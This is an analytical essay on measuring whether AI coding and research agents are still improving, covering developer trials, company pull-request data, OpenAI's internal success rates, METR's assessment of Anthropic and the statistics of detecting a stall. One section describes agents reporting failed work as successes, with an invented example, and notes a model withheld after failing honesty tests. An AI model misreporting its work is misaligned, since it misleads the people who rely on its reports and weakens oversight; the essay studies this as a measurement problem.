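### Trials with and without AI tools

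Other studies measure how much faster people work with AI. Randomised trials are the most trustworthy because chance decides who uses AI, or on which tasks, so enthusiasts can't select themselves into one group. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three company trials with 4,867 developers and found that they completed 26% more tasks with AI. The tool only suggested completions for code as they typed, so this result is for an earlier generation of AI coding tools.

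METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, had the opposite result. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected to be faster. The finding is sound for those people and tools, but the tools are long out of date.

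A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from 15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and of 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers.

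METR considers its own estimates unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, especially after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which the trial ruled out AI. Some developers ran agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

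A trial can show a false plateau if developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 60% of the time on two of them and 10% on the other eight. The average saving is 20%, but if the developer withholds those two tasks, the trial measures 10%. A year later, better agents save 60% on six of the tasks and still 10% on the other four, so the average saving has doubled to 40%. If the developer now withholds all six, the trial still measures 10%.

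A trial with fixed tasks avoids this problem. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* describes one that ran in July and August 2026 at a large IT services firm based in India. Each participant worked for seven hours on 14 tasks in an internal application whose code had never been online, so no model could have memorised it. The trial randomly assigned participants to work with no AI, with only Anthropic's small Haiku model, or with Haiku and the larger Sonnet and Opus models. The registry lists the trial as completed.

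The relevant comparison is between the two groups with AI. If researchers repeated this trial every year and the newest models helped people no more than the previous year's, that would be good evidence of a stall in assisted programming. But hidden tests grade the code, so a plateau in its readability could go unnoticed. A day is also too short for a bad design to cause problems.

### More pull requests and less human review

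Company data cover much longer periods. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Hao He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

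AI probably caused only part of that increase. The researchers estimated a gain of about 1.5 times by comparing developers' output before and after they adopted AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Other statistical methods gave smaller effects, one of them only 14%. There is little sign that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company gave its engineers unlimited access to AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

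These figures can't show whether the models were still improving. Three new Claude models came out during the study, but developers were also using AI more each month. The researchers also tested a made-up release date in August 2025 and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. The gain grew with experience, from 1.51 times after three months of AI use to 1.99 times after nine. If people were learning to delegate more, output could keep rising for months after the models stopped improving.

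The decline in human code review is worrying enough to outweigh the encouraging output figures. People reviewed 89% of pull requests at first and 68% by the end, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, so the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

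Merge and revert rates changed little. The share of pull requests that the company merged gradually fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. LeadDev reports a similar result from a University of Chicago analysis of 1,000 organisations, in which an AI agent raised output without making reverts more common.

Stable rates like these are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as the researchers argue, but poor evidence about gradual improvement or decline. The merge rate depends on how closely reviewers look, so a company can keep it high, whatever the agents submit, by approving more changes without reading them. Reverts catch faults that people notice quickly and can remove by undoing one change. Nobody would have reverted the web shop's discount code, for example, because it worked for months before it made refunds impossible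 to calculate.

### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed the work further, from lines of code to published software. Their paper of May 2026 covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matches each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who was similarly active a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

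| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, was 180% higher, but releases were only 30% higher. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate these figures. To check this, the researchers studied developers who had adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Their commits were 23% higher in the long run, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside a developer, so a busy period is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

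This study offers better evidence that model quality matters. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off in mid-2025, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's best models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The effect of automatic completion showed no such rise in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change. Before Opus 4.5, the levelling off could have looked like a plateau in how much agents add to a developer's output.

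Output that reaches users has responded less to AI coding tools. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't grow, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no time for more of them.

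### How output can stand still while capability grows

Amdahl's law explains much of the difference between coding speed and output. The computer designer Gene Amdahl formulated it for machines with several processors, but it applies to any job in which only one part becomes faster. If that part takes up a share p of the original time and becomes k times as fast, then:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

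Suppose coding is 30% of the work on a program and the other 70% takes as long as before:

| Speed of coding | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.18 times |
| 10 times | 1.37 times |
| 100 times | 1.42 times |
| Instant | 1.43 times |

If developers spend about 30% of their time coding, an agent that improved from 10 to 100 times human speed would raise their output by only 4%, which no study above could distinguish from chance. Speeding up coding alone can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − p), where p is the share of working time spent on coding. For the Microsoft developers who said they spent 11% of their week on coding, that limit would be 1.12.

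Faster coding can also slow down the rest of the job. If coding takes 30% of the total time and code review takes 10%, making coding ten times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.37. That factor falls to 1.20 if the extra code doubles review time.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a stricter model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort and neither can easily replace the other. In their best fit, when the previous stage produces A times as much, the next one produces more by this factor:

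(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The factor stays below 1.59 however large A becomes. Five such steps lead from lines of code to releases, so an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%. The researchers call their model highly stylised. Agents that work alongside developers have raised releases by about 20%, which suggests that they already help with more than writing code.

Output grows much more when agents take over new parts of the job. If agents made 70% of the work ten times faster instead of 30%, the whole job would go 2.7 times as fast as it would without them. A long stall in releases could therefore mean that agents had stopped spreading into testing, design and review, but it could equally mean that companies hadn't reorganised, managers wanted a person to approve every release, or customers didn't want more software. Productivity data measure the combined effect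 of these factors, so they rarely show which one caused a stall.

### What reviews add, and how they lose value

Productivity data are a poor measure of quality because they count a bad pull request as much as a good one. Careful reviewers judge whether the code is good, so their acceptance rates are direct evidence of the quality that tests miss. These rates are less direct evidence of an agent's own judgment. An agent that could recognise poor code would presumably improve it before submitting, but a rejected patch doesn't show whether the agent failed to see the fault or saw it and couldn't fix it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking agents to review patches that maintainers have already judged. They couldn't expect perfect agreement, because METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had once accepted.

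Everyday review records are becoming less useful for this purpose because people read less of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open-source projects from AI developers and other organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, a share that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who contributed them. Among contributors they call fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

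*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a finding that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that when people get involved, they often steer the agent instead of examining the code independently. The acceptance rate could fall while the agents improve if the least promising changes get the closest review, or rise when the agents don't improve if people approve whatever looks familiar.

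A commissioned study like METR's avoids this weakness because it pays maintainers to read every patch. Repeating it with the models of late 2026 would show whether acceptance has kept rising, provided the maintainers also rejudged some of the old patches. METR warns that standards in open-source projects may shift as agents write and review more of the code, and comparing the old and new judgments of the same patches would reveal such a shift.

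Researchers could also let agents respond to reviewers' comments, as human contributors do, and count the rounds until a maintainer accepts the patch. Evidence on whether AI code needs more rounds is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code, while Hao He and colleagues found no difference at their company. Counting rounds would also show progress that measuring only first attempts would miss. If one model needed four rounds to satisfy a maintainer and its successor needed two, both would fail at the first attempt, but the successor would need half as many rounds of review.

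## Company records of agents at work

METR's maintainers judged a few hundred patches, but an AI company's staff give agents work all day, and the company can record every session. These records cover jobs that somebody needed done, and they could reveal a stall within months. However, staff choose which jobs the agents get, and outsiders see only what the company publishes.

OpenAI has released the most detail, in two posts about its research organisation. The first, from 6 September 2026, gives success rates up to July, and the second, from 18 November, continues to October. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that OpenAI updated its method between the posts, so joining the two series could show a jump or dip that never happened.

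### How OpenAI grades the work

OpenAI uses an agentic classifier, an AI system that judges whether the agent in each session did what the researcher wanted. It groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome.

The success rates probably mostly reflect tasks whose results can be checked, so a plateau in agents' judgment could go unnoticed. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run crashed overnight and restart it, the logs show whether the run restarted, and the classifier can record a success or a failure. If the researcher instead asks for a better way to arrange the experiment, reads the answer and closes the session, there may be no sign of whether the advice was good.

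The classifier will also make mistakes. If it consistently misjudges 10% of successful sessions and 10% of failed ones, a real improvement in the success rate from 20% to 50% will be measured as one from 26% to 50%, so progress will look slower than it is. It would be worse if the error rate changed over time, because agents that wrote more convincing summaries of failed work could raise the measured success rate without completing more work.

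In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, meaning a human correction or instruction while the agent was working. The headline figures in November cover work that agents completed on their own. Unaided success is a better measure for detecting a stall, because researchers could keep an assisted success rate high by helping more. But it misses some progress. If an agent that used to need six corrections on a job now needs one, its unaided success rate on that job is still zero.

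### Success from March to October

According to OpenAI's November post, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains were 23 and 22 percentage points, so there is no sign of a stall on the longer tasks.

The kind of work matters more than the length. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two that appear in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the post:

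| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The lowest score is for inference and serving code, which is ordinary software engineering. This code runs a finished model for its users, so it has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. Monitoring mostly means watching numbers and noticing when something goes wrong. A scale based on human time may also overstate the agents' ability at monitoring, because a person who watches a run for three hours isn't doing difficult work the whole time.

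For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* gives success rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These rates can't show a stall because they cover only one period. An agent that now succeeds at 25% of serving-code tasks might have succeeded at 5% or 30% of them in March, and finding out whether it had improved would require the same breakdown for several periods.

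The September post also includes evidence that doesn't depend on a classifier. Researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main internal channels. Attendance fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. People would be unlikely to stop asking colleagues if the agents' answers were useless, so the decline is consistent with the high score for technical questions. But the number of requests will be a poor measure of future progress, because it can't fall any further once people stop posting.

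### A rough time horizon

The two groups of tasks are enough for a crude estimate of the 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own work. This is a back-of-the-envelope calculation and not a figure from OpenAI. It places the tasks at the geometric midpoints of their ranges, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and converts each success rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at 50%. It then draws a straight line through the two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale:

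| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds at 2.8 hours | −1.21 | −0.16 |
| Log-odds at 5.7 hours | −1.90 | −0.62 |
| Length at which the line reaches zero | 0.85 hours | 2.2 hours |

In March, for example, each doubling of length lowered the log-odds by 0.69. The line is at −1.21 at 2.8 hours, so it reaches zero, or even odds, 1.74 doublings earlier, at about 0.85 hours.

The horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which means it doubled about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest public series, but the calculation is far too rough for the difference to mean much. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the data can't show whether a straight line was the wrong choice. The March horizon is also well below the length of the shortest tasks in the calculation. The choice of midpoints matters less, because if the tasks were really 20%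 shorter in both months, both horizons would shrink by 20% and the doubling time would stay the same.

Drift in the time estimates would cause a larger error. Agents now write more code, and a classifier might give larger code changes longer time estimates. If the estimates for identical work had risen by half between March and October, the true October horizon would be about 1.5 hours and the doubling time nearly nine months.

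### Naam's 9 and 16 minutes

The same kind of data looks much less impressive at an 80% success rate, where Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours for OpenAI's agents and six for Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, is off by a factor of more than 100.

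Naam's explanation for the gap is that real work is messy, while benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score them. Some of the gap may arise because METR timed newcomers to the code instead of experts, but even if the newcomers took ten times as long as experts would, a three- or fourfold gap would remain.

The size of the gap is uncertain because nobody measured the benchmark side of it. Naam's comparison converts ECI scores into horizons, so it has the same weakness as all such conversions. The four hours he gives for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart is 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's. Mythos Preview is older than OpenAI's autumn models, so the real gap is probably larger, but we can only guess by how much.

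An 80% target is also harder to reach in an office than on a benchmark, because some requests are impossible to carry out as written. If 15% of requests are ambiguous, unsolvable or blocked by a broken tool, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this, and says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. A human comparison would help, because a colleague given the same hurried instructions as OpenAI's agents might fail fairly often too.

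If both horizons grew at the same rate, even a 33-fold gap would be only a delay of five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam makes the stronger claim that slow growth at OpenAI is widening the gap. Google's data can't support or contradict this because the chart the company published with the release of Gemini 4 Argon covers only one period.

### How the 50% horizon can pull ahead

OpenAI's success rates do fit the idea that high reliability is lagging. The lines from the previous calculation also give horizons at other success rates:

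| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 2.7 minutes | 1.6 minutes |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third and the 95% horizon shrank, because the October line is flatter. Agents got better at long tasks, but on this line their success rises less steeply as tasks get shorter. Under the constant-hazard model, all three horizons would have grown by the same factor.

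This could happen for ordinary reasons. A researcher might ask an agent to start a run "with the usual settings". A colleague could do it in five minutes because everybody on the team knows those settings. An agent without that knowledge will fail, however clever it is. If enough short tasks are like this, a company's agents could take on harder work every month while somebody still had to check the easy jobs.

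However, the lower rows of the table come from extending the lines far beyond the data. If OpenAI's October figure for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is therefore partly luck, especially as his figure includes the upward adjustment. To show that reliability had stalled, OpenAI would need accurate measurements of success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes over several more months.

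### The tasks that researchers choose

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that part of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The effect can go either way. Here is an invented case in which agents improve and their success rate falls:

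| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Success on hard tasks | 30% | 50% |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 20% | 50% |
| Overall success | 78% | 70% |

Researchers noticed that the agents had become better at hard tasks, so they gave the agents more of them. With the earlier mix of tasks, overall success would have risen to 82%, so the decline in the last row doesn't mean that the agents got worse.

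A change in the mix of work can also make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on jobs involving serving code. If monitoring grows from 30% to 60% of its jobs and serving code makes up the rest, its overall success rate rises from 41% to 57%.

Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes only part of this problem, because three hours of monitoring and three hours of serving code end up in the same group. The September post suggests the bias may be upward, because technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table, were among the uses that grew notably between January and August. But OpenAI also says that researchers were delegating more high-level and long-running tasks, which would tend to lower success rates. A gain as large as a doubling probably includes some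 real improvement, but we can't tell how much from the published rates.

Greater spending also makes the rise in success harder to interpret. At list prices, the median researcher's agent use came to more than $600 a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. The heaviest tenth of users reached $23,000 a day or more. Agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from half a day in May. If researchers are spending more on each task, the extra spending explains some of the higher success. If they are running more tasks, they may be handing over jobs that weren't worth the trouble before.

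Company records provide the least evidence about agents' ability to do the kinds of work people delegate least. OpenAI sorted agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal share of that output. If researchers keep the planning for themselves, records of delegated work will contain very little evidence of whether agents are getting better at it.

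### Complaints about quality and judgment

Many of the complaints OpenAI's researchers made to the company about the agents' work concern things that no test checks. TechRadar lists weaknesses in research judgment, software quality, planning experiments and producing reliable results. Infobae reports that some researchers said the agents lacked "research taste" and called some of their output "AI slop", which people have to review closely before running it at a larger scale. Staff still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing.

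The same people value the agents highly. In one poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Another survey asked 101 staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. These answers are consistent with the complaints, because an agent that does a third of the work well and leaves the rest to people can be extremely useful.

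Complaints reflect how capable agents are at one time, and standards rise with experience, so researchers could be just as dissatisfied next year with much better agents. A comparison between two OpenAI releases is more informative. OpenAI asked staff who came up with the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the pre-training researchers credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but started working well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

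This is a small step, and it depends on a few people's memories of who thought of what, but it suggests improvement in a kind of judgment that benchmarks rarely measure. One pre-training researcher who still felt better than the agents at picking ideas had no confidence that this would last. If people were still making the same remarks after several more generations of agents, while success on well-defined tasks kept rising, that would be a hint that the agents' judgment had plateaued.

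### Reporting finished work accurately

TechRadar also mentions work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. An agent that reports its own failures saves most of that effort. Accurate reporting is a separate ability from doing the work, and a new model can be worse at it than the old one. In this invented example, each model attempts 100 tasks:

| | Older model | Newer model |
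|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46 | 60 |
| Failures reported as successes | 5 | 16 |
| Share of reported successes that are false | 10% | 21% |

The newer model is more capable, and a chart of completed tasks would show steady progress. But a researcher who could once trust nine in ten reports can now trust fewer than eight in ten, and may have to check them all. The time spent on extra checking could offset the gain in ability.

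In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests that included honesty. Any record of agents at work should include honesty scores alongside success rates, because a classifier that relies on an agent's account of its work can be misled as easily as a person can.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

OpenAI's numbers are self-reported, but Anthropic has had an outside assessment, which METR published on 5 November after 11 weeks with the company's data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews.

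METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

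Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes, revela estudio* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though METR stressed that this number was very uncertain. Most of the help came from agents assisting people rather than working alone. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

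In informal polls, staff who used the strongest internal model gave a much higher estimate of their own gains, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual speed isn't the same as company speed. The two figures needn't conflict, though. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

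METR's search for bottlenecks is the most relevant to whether progress could plateau. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of these limits changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion.

The doubling is good evidence against a general stall at Anthropic up to October, but weaker evidence about any single skill in software engineering. AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could have risen just as fast while maintenance or judgment did not improve. METR acknowledges that AECI may overstate real improvement. The earlier period METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 25% higher, the speed-up would be a factor of 1.5 instead of 1.9.

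### Redactions and rival explanations

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, from METR's report of about 100 pages. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help others go faster. Naam considers the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

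METR has some independence from the companies it assesses. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also criticised its host, Anthropic, after comparing the risk report the company published in August with a private version and other internal data. It said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

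thezvi points out that the unreleased models make a difference to the result. With only public models, one could read Anthropic's record as a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old pace. A company estimate published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and METR's newer internal models raised it to 1.9.

The result surprised the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team, which hadn't expected a substantial one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in its own safety policy.

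Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so a company that was behind and adopted methods already in use elsewhere would appear to accelerate even if the frontier moved at its usual speed. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the change. That is compatible with METR's finding on training compute if the money went into staff, data or experiments, but AI would then account for less of the acceleration.

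OpenAI's figures fit the catching-up explanation better than a doubling in the pace of progress across the industry. Its internal index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. TechRadar warns that the two use different benchmarks, but taken at face value, OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. Anthropic's models now compete for first place, so the company has nobody left to catch up with. Its pace should soon fall back towards the earlier rate if catching up caused most of the acceleration, but hold or increase if AI assistance did. The delay to Anthropic's next pre-training run will make either outcome harder to see.

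## Telling a stall from noise

The delay to Anthropic's next pre-training run may leave some flat months in the charts for early 2027, but a few flat months prove very little. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. That uncertainty is easier to compare with the trend when both are in doublings:

- width of the interval: log₂(66/5) ≈ 3.7 doublings
- standard error (the typical size of a chance error): 3.7 / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.95 doublings

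This treats the interval as symmetrical, although it really extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate of 12 hours and only 1.3 below it.

Suppose METR later measures a second model, with an independent error of the same size. The difference between the two results has a standard error of 0.95 × √2, or 1.34 doublings. Equal scores would contradict the trend only if it predicted a rise of at least 1.96 × 1.34, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a rise that large takes nine and a half months.

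Even after nine and a half months, this test would miss a complete stop half the time, because the second score would be higher than the first by chance and so compatible with the trend. METR would need to wait about 13 and a half months to have an 80% chance of detecting the stop. False alarms are common too. If a model's true horizon is twice its predecessor's, its measured horizon still has a 23% chance of being shorter.

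Measuring more models helps only modestly. With seven models released at even intervals, a flat line would be inconsistent with the trend after about seven and a half months instead of nine and a half. Detecting a slowdown to half the old pace would take about 15 months.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

These waiting times assume independent errors, but METR gives every model the same tasks. If the suite contains unusually easy long tasks, older and newer models both score higher, and much of the error cancels when they are compared. LawrenceC, a METR employee, made this point in reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, which criticizes the wide intervals. The reply also said that differences between models are generally significant. METR was more cautious in January 2026, describing the error bars for such comparisons as "a bit smaller".

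How much smaller depends on the correlation r between the two errors. If each has standard error s, the difference has a standard error of s × √(2(1 − r)). With s at 0.95 doublings, a flat result would contradict the trend after these waits:

| Correlation between errors | Expected rise needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 doublings | 9.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1.9 doublings | 6.7 months |
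| 0.8 | 1.2 doublings | 4.2 months |
| 0.9 | 0.8 doublings | 3.0 months |

Researchers can't work out r from the published intervals, because METR calculates each model's interval separately. They could estimate it from METR's data by repeatedly drawing a random sample of tasks and refitting both models on the same sample.

A paired comparison checks two models' results against each other task by task. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks. Both pass 40 and both fail another 40. Of the remaining 20, the newer model passes 16 and the older one passes the other 4, so their scores are 56% and 44%. If two equally good models attempted different sets of 100 tasks, a gap that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time. Because these models attempted the same tasks, the comparison can use just the 20 tasks where their results differed, and two equally good models would split those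 20 at least as unevenly as 16–4 only about 1% of the time.

Testing models on the same tasks doesn't help when a new model is unusually good at a few of them. When METR used only the private tasks in its suite, its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell mainly because it had done far better than Opus 4.5 on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. But the rise from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings with them and roughly half that without them. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6, which was then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

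Errors in the task times don't cancel out either. METR thinks most of its longest tasks are probably shorter than their listed times, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. This mainly inflates the horizons of the best models, since weaker ones rarely pass those tasks. By one very uncertain estimate, correcting the times would cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% but hardly change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If a new suite had more accurate times, the first models tested on it could seem to have stalled only because earlier models' horizons had been inflated.

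### Testing for a break in the trend

A series with many models allows a better test than comparing two points. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of these four measures: a single straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for models with and without training in step-by-step reasoning, and five smooth curves that get steeper over time.

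A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data that wasn't used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early results and measured its errors on models from the following months, using six months as the main test period. Then it added one more result to the early data and repeated the process. Suppose the single line predicts an index of 167 in December, the bent line predicts 162, and the true value is 163. The bent line is closer, but one unusual model could explain that, so the better curve has to predict well over many rounds. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out any one result would change the ranking.

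Three of the four measures had sped up. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast after an initial jump. Several other accelerating curves predicted them nearly as well, so the exact pace remains uncertain. A single straight line worked best for the fourth measure, WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't aimed their recent training at problems like WeirdML's. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in pace.

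The same method could find a slowdown, but not with the same eight curves. The five smooth ones can only bend upwards. The pair of lines separates models at the arrival of reasoning, so it can't show a change among the reasoning models. The bent line has only one bend, which may already be taken up by the acceleration of 2024. To find a slowdown, Epoch AI would have to allow a second bend, start the data after 2024, or add curves that flatten.

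The choice of data matters just as much. By default, Epoch AI includes only models that beat every earlier score, so if progress stopped, the data would end at the last record. Two of the three other versions it tried are more useful for detecting a stall. One records the best score available on each day, so a stall would appear as a lengthening flat stretch. The other includes every main release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not it set a record. Records are also partly luck, so the scores that follow a very lucky one can look like a stall even when the later models are slightly better.

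### The early part of an S-curve

An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and approaches a ceiling. In the usual form, the logistic curve, growth in absolute terms is fastest halfway to the ceiling, at the inflection point. If L is the ceiling and y the current value, the curve is below its original exponential path by a factor of 1 − y/L. In doublings, that shortfall is:

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from exponential growth |
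|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 doublings |
| 10% | 0.15 doublings |
| 50% | 1 doubling |
| 75% | 2 doublings |
| 90% | 3.3 doublings |

At 12 hours, a curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is only 0.18 doublings below exponential growth, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is 0.02 below. A single measurement has a standard error of 0.95 doublings, so nobody could tell either curve from exponential growth. Even at the inflection point, the shortfall is only about as large as that error.

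We therefore cannot reliably estimate the ceiling from early data, as *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) explains in general terms. METR does not fit an S-curve to its own series for the same reason, since tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

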